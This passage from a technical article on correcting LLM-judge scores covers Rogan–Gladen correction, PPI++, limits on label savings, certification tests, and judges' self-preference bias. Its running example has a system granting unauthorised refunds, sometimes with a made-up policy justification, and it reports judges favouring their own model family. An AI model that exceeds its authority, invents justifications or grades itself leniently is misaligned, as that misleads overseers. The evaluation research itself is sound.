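Lee and colleagues checked the result by simulation, with a true pass rate of 0.50 in the test set and between 0.25 and 0.75 in the calibration set. The Rogan–Gladen estimate was unbiased throughout, while the alternatives were biased whenever the two pass rates differed. But the simulated judge was designed to have the same error rates in both sets. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a real judge's error rates could differ between the sets because of output length, output style or prompt type.

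### Equal quality, different scores

Suppose systems A and B both have a true pass rate of 0.80, and the judge passes 90% of the good outputs from each. When A grants an unauthorised refund, it gives no justification, and the judge passes 30% of these answers. When B grants one, it adds a paragraph about the policy that supposedly allows it, and the judge passes 50%. The judge's specificity is then 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B.

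| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Judged pass rate | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| Corrected with the system's own error rates | 0.800 | 0.800 |

B's raw score is 4 points higher than A's, although the true gain is zero. Correcting both scores with A's error rates increases the false gain to 6.7 points. With 1,000 outputs from each system and the earlier calibration set of 150 good and 50 bad outputs, a typical 95% interval for the gain would be 0.6 to 12.7 points, which excludes zero.

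To see where the 6.7 comes from, compare B's judged pass rate with the rate it would have if A's error rates applied to it. The difference is θ(q1B − q1A) + (1 − θ)(q0A − q0B), and the correction divides it by A's J:

error = [θ(q1B − q1A) + (1 − θ)(q0A − q0B)]/J.

Here the error is 0.20 × 0.20/0.60 = 0.067, or 6.7 points. If J were 0.30 and the specificities still differed by 0.20, the error would be 13.3 points.

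Sharing error rates also can't change which system comes out ahead. The specificity term is the same for both systems, so it cancels when the tester subtracts one corrected rate from the other, leaving

(p for B − p for A)/J.

This is the raw difference scaled up, so if the raw scores favour the wrong system, the corrected ones do too, by a wider margin. In a regression test, this could hide a decline. If B's true pass rate were 0.74, its judged rate would be 0.74 × 0.90 + 0.26 × 0.50 = 0.796, still above A's 0.78. A real fall of 6 points would look like a gain of 1.6 points before correction and 2.7 after.

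### Fiedler's simulations

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two systems whose true pass rates differ by 5 points. The judge's sensitivity equals its specificity for each system, so the error formula simplifies to (θ − 0.5) × ΔJ/J, where ΔJ is the difference between the two systems' values of J. If the tester applies one system's error rates, with a J of 0.30, to the other system, with a true pass rate of 0.75, a ΔJ of only 0.05 causes an error of 4.2 points, nearly as large as the 5-point difference between the systems.

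In one set of simulations, Fiedler kept ΔJ at 0.05 and varied J. The intervals from shared error rates contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate J, and even less often as J fell. In the other set, J for the first system stayed at 0.30 while ΔJ rose from zero. Once ΔJ reached 0.30, the shared correction was more biased and had lower coverage than the raw scores. Using separate error rates for each system removed much of the bias but made the Rogan–Gladen estimates very noisy. PPI++ with separate calibration sets kept coverage close to 95% throughout.

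### Two models answering exam questions

Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark of multiple-choice, exam-style questions mentioned earlier. Both models wrote out their reasoning. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw the reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key replaced human labels. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for the test.

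The judges' J differed between the two models, especially in biology:

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |

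For the shared correction, Fiedler measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as a team might when comparing a new system with an existing one. The next table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points. PPI++ uses the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models. The separate Rogan–Gladen correction uses twice as many.

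| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, separate | PPI++, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
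| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but both judges' raw scores put Qwen well ahead. The shared correction roughly doubled this false lead, and its intervals firmly excluded the true difference. Most of the error came from a difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma's. When Fiedler applied Qwen's error rates to Gemma, Gemma's estimated score fell from 70% to 24%, although its true score was 77%.

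Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided the confident mistake, but with J so close to zero their intervals were over 90 points wide. PPI++ did best. Its intervals contained the true lead in maths. In biology it got the sign right but overstated Gemma's lead by about 9 or 10 points, and with twice as many labels its intervals narrowed and excluded the true value for both judges. Since the calibration questions were a random sample, PPI++ should not be systematically wrong. Fiedler used a single random split of the questions, so an unlucky calibration set is a likely explanation, and the matching errors under the two judges may both come from that split.

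The same experiment also shows that a judge's error rates can change from one subject to another, even when the system stays the same. Mistral Large's J on Qwen's answers was 0.52 in maths, 0.45 in engineering, 0.38 in biology and 0.18 in law. A tester who measures a judge's error rates on one kind of question therefore can't assume that they hold for another.

### Judges and their own model family

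One known reason a judge's error rates differ between systems is self-preference, the judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it in a form that fits the correction formula directly. Twelve models graded one another's outputs against pass-or-fail criteria that a program could also check. For each judge and system, the study computed how often the judge passed a criterion that the system had failed, which is one minus the judge's specificity for that system.

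On LiveCodeBench, where the criteria were 5,685 tests of computer code, most judges made this mistake more often with their own outputs than with those of unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it about 1.8 times as often, GPT-oss-120B about 6 times and GPT-5 about 20 times. GPT-5 showed this large difference even though it was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing the code may misunderstand it again when grading, so the difference need not come from favouritism. The effect on the correction is the same in either case.

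The effect was weaker on two other tests. On IFEval, which tests following instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but few were clearly above it. On HealthBench, a test of medical chat with more subjective criteria, some judges were harsher on their own outputs, including Llama 4 Maverick with a ratio of 0.71. The judges' preferences still shifted HealthBench scores by up to 10 points, compared with a majority vote of five judges. In the running example, a ratio of 1.5 would raise the judge's rate of wrongful passes from 30% to 45% on its own outputs. If the score for those outputs were corrected with error rates measured on an unrelated system, it would be 5 points too high.

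A judge's bias can also benefit related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers from the same four families, but no judge saw its own outputs. Measuring bias by how much more often a judge favours its own family than it favours the others confuses bias with answer quality. By that measure, Qwen had a bias of 16.0 points and Yi had none, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

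Awuni and colleagues instead held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Each model family did better under its own judge than under the other three, by 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. Adding human verdicts on quality to the analysis did not reduce the effect. Familiarity may partly explain it, because text from a judge's own family was easier for that judge to predict. Allowing for this reduced the measured preference by 61%, though the researchers do not treat that as proof of cause.

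*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports a similar pattern among judges that also handle images, with a preference in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. Using a stronger judge does not reliably reduce the bias. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of similar quality and found that the more capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more biased. But two other language models decided which answers were similar in quality, so their own preferences could have affected the result.

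Choosing a judge from an unrelated family removes this cause but leaves others. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 31B rejected 25% of the correct answers from Gemma 3, an older model in the same family, and fewer than 3% of Qwen's. Mistral Large, which belongs to neither family, rejected almost the same shares. Something about Gemma 3's correct answers evidently led both judges to reject them more often.

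### Six judges grading the same legal answers

In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), 12 systems wrote solutions to 15 German law cases, and six judges scored the same solutions from 0 to 100, with 50 as the pass mark. Human reviewers, who didn't know who wrote each solution, graded 30 solutions by people (half of them written with AI help) and 15 by AI systems. The last two columns show how far each judge's average score was above or below the reviewers' average.

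| Judge | Pass rate of the 12 systems | Difference from humans on human-written solutions | Difference on AI-written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 58% | −2.1 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59% | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62% | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 0.6 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 6.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88% | 8.7 | 16.7 |

The pass rate depended heavily on the judge. Subtracting each judge's measured difference from the human scores narrowed the range from 58–88% to 46–62%, which is still wide. The last two columns suggest why a single correction per judge may not be enough. A tester who measured Gemini's leniency on the human-written solutions and subtracted it from Gemini's scores for the AI-written ones would leave those scores about 11 points too high. The exact size of this gap is uncertain because there were only 15 AI-written solutions.

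The ranking of the systems was far more stable. GPT-5.4-mini, the benchmark's main judge, had a rank correlation of between 0.92 and 0.97 with each of the other judges. Nagl and colleagues take this as one reason to think that any preference judges have for systems from their own provider is limited. But the best and worst systems were more than 30 points apart, so a judge could favour a system by several points and barely change the rank correlation.

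One pair of neighbours may show such a preference. GPT-5.4-mini scored its own solutions 2.5 points above DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, while the other five judges all scored DeepSeek's higher, by 5 to 11 points. DeepSeek gave itself the largest lead. Fifteen cases are too few to rule out chance or to show which judges were right.

### Why similar values of J are not enough

Before relying on a shared correction, Fiedler recommends checking both J and whether ΔJ is close to zero, given its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing error rates, and in the biology test the intervals for both judges excluded zero. Fiedler treats an interval that includes zero as necessary for sharing but not sufficient.

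The second check can miss a problem, because an interval that includes zero may only mean that the calibration set was small. In the maths test, both intervals for ΔJ included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a false and statistically significant lead. For Mistral Large, the estimated ΔJ was −0.12, too small to distinguish from zero with the labels available. Fiedler calculates that differences of that size explain about 5 of the 7 points by which the shared correction underestimated Gemma's score.

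J can also be equal for two systems whose error rates differ, because it adds sensitivity and specificity. If the judge is more lenient with system B than with system A, sensitivity might rise from 0.90 to 0.95 and specificity fall from 0.70 to 0.65, which leaves J at 0.60. If B's true pass rate is 0.80, its judged pass rate is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.83. Correcting this with A's error rates gives 0.883, which is 8.3 points too high. Favouritism would typically raise the pass rate for good and bad outputs alike, so ΔJ is a poor way to detect it.

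On Fiedler's engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was 0.64 on Gemma's answers and 0.80 on Qwen's, a difference too large to be chance. Its sensitivity differed slightly in the other direction, and the interval for ΔJ included zero. Gemma's true lead was 1.2 points, but the shared correction gave 20.8. A tester should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, which is possible when both are reported for each system, as Fiedler advises. The tester should then put the differences into the error formula to see how many points they could add to the comparison.

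Showing that the error rates are close enough takes many labels. Suppose the tester wants to know to within 2 points how much a difference in specificity distorts B's corrected rate. If the true pass rate is 0.80 and J is 0.60, the tester has to measure that difference to within 6 points. This takes about 490 bad outputs from each system, and finding them means labeling about 2,450 randomly chosen outputs from each. With those human labels, the tester could compare the two systems' pass rates directly to within 2.2 points and wouldn't need the judge.

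### Labelling both systems

Sometimes the tester knows why the error rates differ. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.80 on short answers and 0.40 on long ones, whichever system wrote them. If a quarter of A's bad answers are long and three quarters of B's are, specificity is 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B, as in the example above. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group and combining the results. The tester could then reuse A's labels for B, provided that only length affects the judge's error rates. Answers are harder to group by style or subject, and each extra group leaves fewer labels for the others.

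Without such knowledge, it is safer to have humans label a random sample of outputs from every system in the comparison. The outputs should answer the same items, the humans should not know which system wrote them, and the judge should grade them by the same procedure as in the test. The tester can then apply PPI++ to each system using that system's labels.

In the example of A and B, with 1,000 judged outputs from each system, 200 labels per system give a margin of about 7 points for the difference between them, if the two sets of outputs are independent. Splitting the original 200 labels equally between the systems gives a margin of about 10 points. Both intervals centre on the true difference of zero. The shared correction had a narrower margin of 6 points, but its interval was centred on a false gain of 6.7 points. A team would need far more labels to detect a 3-point improvement.

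When the judge changes but the system does not, the tester can run the new judge on outputs that humans have already graded and measure its error rates without new human work. A new version of the system, however, produces new outputs, with new mistakes for the judge to catch.

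## When a large judge-graded test beats a small human-graded one

If every system needs its own human labels, a tester might do better to drop the judge and report the human pass rate. In the running example, humans pass about 160 of 200 randomly chosen outputs, which gives a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/200), or 5.5 points. With 1,000 judge verdicts added, the margins from an earlier section were 8.9 points for Rogan–Gladen, 5.8 for PPI and 4.7 for PPI++, so only PPI++ has a smaller margin than the human labels alone.

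For the weaker system, whose judged rate is ten points too high, even unlimited uncorrected verdicts are no more accurate than 25 human labels. For the stronger system, whose judged rate is off by two points, unlimited verdicts are as accurate as 400 labels.

### How many labels the verdicts replace

PPI++ improves on the human labels to the extent that the judge's verdicts predict them.

Suppose the judge has graded so many outputs that the tester knows p exactly. With the best weight λ, the variance of the PPI++ estimate is

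θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ²)/m,

where m is the number of human labels and ρ is the correlation between label and verdict. Human labels alone have variance θ(1 − θ)/m, so the judge saves a share ρ² of the labels needed for a given precision. For pass-or-fail grading,

ρ² = J × [P(good | judge passes) − P(good | judge fails)].

In the running example, 92% of the outputs that the judge passes are good, compared with 36% of those it fails. The difference is 0.56, so ρ² = 0.60 × 0.56 = 0.34. With unlimited verdicts, 200 human labels give an estimate as precise as 301 labels would without the judge. The first 1,000 verdicts are equivalent to 78 extra labels, and the next 9,000 to only 20 more.

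The same formula gives the precision of the other methods:

| Method | Variance with unlimited verdicts, relative to human labels alone | Margin with 1,000 verdicts (points) | Margin with unlimited verdicts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | (1 − ρ²)/ρ² | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| PPI++ | 1 − ρ² | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen with known error rates | 0 | 4.3 | 0 |

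Judges A and B have the same error rates, so a single verdict from either saves the same number of labels. With five votes per output in both samples, Judge A's ρ² rises from 0.34 to 0.76, while Judge B's stays at 0.34.

### Why the saving is at most half for strong systems

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that an unbiased method using only a random sample of human labels and the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts can save at most a share ρ² of the human labels. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the system's true pass rate. In that case, the judge can replace at most half of the human labels, even if its verdicts are free.

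For example, suppose the judge from the running example grades 1,000 outputs from a better system, with a true pass rate of 0.90. It wrongly fails 90 of the 900 good outputs. It correctly fails 70 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly passes the other 30. Its agreement rate is 88%, slightly below the system's pass rate. Of the 160 outputs it fails, 90 are good, so most of its "fail" grades are wrong.

This happens whenever the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad outputs. The judge's mistakes are its wrongful fails plus its wrongful passes, while the bad outputs are its correct fails plus the same wrongful passes. So there must be at least as many wrongful fails as correct ones. At least half of the outputs that the judge fails are then good, so the bracket in the formula for ρ² can't exceed one half. Since J can't exceed 1, ρ² can't exceed one half either. In this example it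 is only 0.24.

The judge in the running example agrees with humans on 86% of outputs, more than the system's pass rate of 80%, so the limit of one half does not apply to it, but a more general version does. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, where ε is at most 1, its verdicts reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. Reducing the labels tenfold therefore requires a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the system. If the system's true pass rate is 95%, the judge must agree with humans on at least 99% of outputs.

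A judge can agree with humans often and still save no human labels. Suppose a system's true pass rate is 0.90 and a judge passes 90% of its outputs at random. The judge agrees with humans on 82% of the outputs and its pass rate is right, but it saves no labels because its verdicts are unrelated to which outputs are good. Youden's J is more informative than agreement. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² lies between 4θ(1 − θ)J² and J, which puts the saving in the running example between 23% and 60%.

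The worst case for a judge is a system that gets right everything the judge gets right and more. Suppose the questions have two possible answers and the judge grades by comparing the system's answers with its own. The judge then marks each additional correct answer wrong, so the best of several such systems gets the lowest score. In this case, the verdicts save at most a ninth of the labels.

### Savings on real benchmarks

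Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving in labels for several benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they replaced the answer key with the judge's own answers. The resulting verdicts saved less than half of the labels, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts saved nearly half of the labels for some systems and less for the others.

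These models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer judges do not necessarily save more labels. The error rates that Chen and colleagues measured on Chatbot Arena votes imply that using GPT-5.2 as the judge would save about 22% of the labels when comparing Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 2% when comparing it with Qwen3-235B. People often disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better, and this limits how well any judge can predict a single vote.

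A judge can provide more information by reporting a probability instead of a verdict. When Dorner and colleagues used the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer on MMLU, the savings rose for every system. They slightly exceeded half for Llama 3 70B, which was five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below half for the stronger Claude 3.5.

Dividing the test into subjects could help if the judge is stronger than the system in some of them. But even when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the saving exceeded half in only 6 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

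The proof doesn't assume that the judge is a language model, so it also covers crowdworkers who are less accurate than the system they grade. Large savings are more likely when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when the system under test is weak, as a cheap model that a company wants to use in its products may be.

### When the Rogan–Gladen correction is worth using

Lee and colleagues asked when the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a lower variance than human labels alone, assuming unlimited verdicts and the same number of human labels. In large samples, their condition is

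θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ)·q0(1 − q0) + θ·q1(1 − q1)]/J².

This is equivalent to ρ² ≥ 1/2, as the table above also implies, because (1 − ρ²)/ρ² is below 1 only when ρ² is above 1/2. Dorner and colleagues' limit applies up to ρ² = 1/2, which is where this condition begins to hold. If the judge is no more accurate than the system, the Rogan–Gladen estimate therefore cannot be more precise than the human labels used to calibrate it.

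If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the condition can't hold at any pass rate unless both are at least 0.854. When both are 0.90, it holds for true pass rates between 0.17 and 0.83, and when both are 0.95, it holds for rates between 0.06 and 0.94. The judge in the running example, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70, doesn't meet the condition at any pass rate.

Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models. None met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers, even GPT-4.1-mini met it, so the same judge can be worth using on one task and not on another.

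The comparison assumes that humans have labelled outputs from the system under test. If they have not, a human-only estimate is impossible, and the only option may be to reuse human labels of another system's outputs to correct the judge's results with Rogan–Gladen.

### Certifying that a failure rate is below a limit

Sometimes a tester only needs to know whether a system's failure rate is below some limit α, such as 25%. Feng and colleagues designed a certification test for this. The null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at or above α, and the system is certified only if the data make that implausible. The tester chooses an error level, here 5%, which is the risk of certifying a system whose failure rate is exactly α.

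Feng and colleagues count a failure as a "positive", so their true positive rate is the judge's specificity, q0, and their false positive rate is 1 − q1. The test has four steps:

1. Have humans and the judge grade a small random sample, and estimate q0 and q1 from it.
2. Translate the limit into a judged limit, which is the failure rate that the judge would report for a system exactly at α: α′ = q0·α + (1 − q1)(1 − α).
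3. Lower the judged limit to allow for chance. With n judge verdicts, m0 bad outputs and m1 good outputs in the human-labelled sample, the critical value is c = α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + (1 − α)²·q1(1 − q1)/m1].
4. Certify the system if the judge's failure rate on the large test is below c.

Suppose the limit is 25% and the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. Humans have labelled 100 outputs, including 25 failures, and the judge has graded 10,000. The judged limit is 0.90 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.30. The three variance terms are 0.000021 for the judge-graded test, 0.000225 for the specificity estimate and 0.000675 for the sensitivity estimate. The square root of their sum is 0.0303, so the critical value is 0.30 − 1.645 × 0.0303 = 0.250.

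The judge must therefore report a failure rate below 25.0%, which corresponds to a true rate of (0.250 − 0.10)/0.80 = 18.8%. With the 100 human labels alone, the observed failure rate must be below 17.9%. The judge's 10,000 verdicts relax the requirement by less than one percentage point, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 100 labels.

The last column below shows the same calculation for the other methods, giving the approximate chance that each would certify a system with a true failure rate of 20%, which is safely under the limit.

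| Test | Estimated failure rate must be below | Chance of certifying a system that fails 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 17.9% | 30% |
| Feng and colleagues' test | 18.8% | 37% |
| PPI | 19.8% | 48% |
| PPI++ | 20.5% | 57% |
| Judge with known error rates | 24.1% | nearly 100% |

A small part of PPI's advantage arises because the PPI tests calculate their margins at the estimated failure rate, while the human-only test and Feng and colleagues' test calculate them at the limit. If the human-only test also used the estimated rate, its figure would be 18.6%.

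### How good the judge has to be

Feng and colleagues prove that, in large samples, their test is more likely than human labels alone to certify a system with true failure rate R < α if

J² > [α²·q0(1 − q0)/R + (1 − α)²·q1(1 − q1)/(1 − R)]/[R(1 − R)].

As R approaches the limit, this becomes Lee and colleagues' condition. With a limit of 25% and a true failure rate of 20%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 0.89 for both, so the judge in the example barely qualifies and the judge from the running example does not. With the same sample sizes, the running example's judge would require a true failure rate below 15.4%, compared with 17.9% for human labels alone.

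The requirement is much harder to meet when failures are rare, as they should be in a safety test. If the limit is 5% and the system fails 2% of the time, the judge needs both sensitivity and specificity above 0.98. Otherwise it rejects more good outputs than there are real failures, and a small error in estimating its false rejection rate can hide the difference between 2% and 5%.

### Tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers

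Feng and colleagues tried the procedure on three datasets with existing human labels. In Jigsaw (toxic online comments) and Hate Speech Offensive (tweets), the systems under test were small Qwen and Llama models that classified each text, and a failure was a wrong classification. In SafeRLHF, the system was the chatbot Alpaca-7B, and a failure was an unsafe answer. The judges were Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each combination of system and judge, they drew new samples 1,000 times and counted wrong decisions at many limits.

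All the methods kept wrongful certifications at about the intended 5%. With reliable judges, Feng and colleagues' test certified acceptable systems considerably more often than human labels alone, but with poor judges it did worse. The PPI tests usually did better than Feng and colleagues' test, especially with poor judges. None of these methods did nearly as well as a test given the judge's true error rates.

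In simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, Feng and colleagues' test lost its advantage over human labels alone when the judge became less sensitive. The judge's specificity was fixed at 0.95. When its sensitivity was also 0.95, the test easily beat human labels alone. When sensitivity fell to 0.50, human labels alone did at least as well.

Feng and colleagues accept lower power than PPI in exchange for a test that reports the judge's error rates, but this trade-off is avoidable. Their test uses the human labels only to measure the judge, and ignores the labels' direct evidence of how often the system fails. Chen and colleagues study a maximum likelihood estimator, which finds the combination of true pass rate, sensitivity and specificity that makes all the labels and verdicts most probable. It provides the same error rates, and in large samples it is as precise as PPI++.

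### Does the 5% guarantee hold in small samples?

The theorem proved by Feng and colleagues limits the risk of wrongful certification to 5% plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, 1/√m0 and 1/√m1. This is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee they describe, which would keep the risk within 5% for any number of labels. They don't state how large the remainder is. With 25 failures in the human-labelled sample, 1/√25 is 0.20, so the remainder could exceed 5% unless the unstated constant multiplying it is small. The proof also relies on a normal approximation, which Feng and colleagues warn may be inaccurate for very small samples or rare failures.

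The guarantee is therefore asymptotic. The experiments suggest that the approximation works well in the cases tried, but can't establish that it does in others. The method shares one weakness with the simple Rogan–Gladen interval when the judge makes no mistakes in the sample. A judge with a specificity of 0.90 will catch all 25 failures about 7% of the time, and the formula then adds nothing for the uncertainty in the judge's specificity.

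A human-only test can have an exact guarantee, because the number of failures in a random sample follows a binomial distribution. If the true failure rate is 25%, the probability of 17 or fewer failures among 100 outputs is about 4%.

In one of the paper's examples, a small labelled sample led the procedure to certify a hate-speech classifier that was wrong on 41% of tweets, well above the limit of 30%. In the sample of 25 tweets, the judge caught all 8 of the classifier's mistakes but also rejected 9 of its 17 correct answers. The estimated sensitivity was therefore only 0.47, which raised the limit on the judge's reported failure rate to 67%. The judge reported a failure rate of 44.7% on the large test, so the classifier passed. A test using only the 25 human labels, with 8 failures among them, would not have certified it.

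A simple check would have caught this mistake. According to the estimated error rates, the judge should have failed 53% of the answers even if every one had been correct. It failed only 44.7%, which implies a negative number of wrong answers, so the estimates had to be wrong. A tester who gets an impossible result like this should collect more labels before certifying anything.

Choosing the judge on the human-labelled sample can also invalidate the guarantee. If a tester tries several judges on that sample and keeps the one that looks best, its estimated error rates will be too low. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the judge on separate data, or using a stricter error level to account for the number of judges tried.

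### The cost of not knowing the judge's error rates

If a tester knew the judge's error rates exactly, each verdict would be worth ρ² of a human label. In the running example, 10,000 verdicts would then be as informative as about 3,400 labels. When the tester has to estimate the error rates from 200 labels, the same verdicts are worth only 98 extra labels, even with PPI++.

Feng and colleagues suggest narrowing this gap with a larger human-labelled sample. But in the certification example, the tester would need about 4,300 labels to make the uncertainty about the error rates as small as the sampling error of the 10,000 verdicts. With those labels alone, the tester could certify a system with an observed failure rate below 23.9%. The judge-based test would require a rate below 23.7%, so the tester would no longer need the judge.

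Testers can also use prior knowledge about the judge. For example, a tester who is confident that the judge's specificity is above 0.80 can raise an estimate of 0.70 from a small sample to 0.80. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, such bounds made the test more likely to certify acceptable systems, especially with fewer than 50 labels. However, the tightest bounds were within 1% to 5% of the judge's true error rates, which a tester would not normally know. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into a constrained maximum likelihood estimate, and allows them to differ between groups of outputs.

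Trusting wrong values for the judge's error rates can be worse than not knowing the rates. Suppose the judge's sensitivity in the certification example is 0.90, but the tester assumes it is 0.85, perhaps because that was its value on an earlier system. The judged limit then rises from 30% to 33.75%, and with 10,000 verdicts the test certifies almost every system with a true failure rate of 27%, even though the limit on the true rate is 25%.
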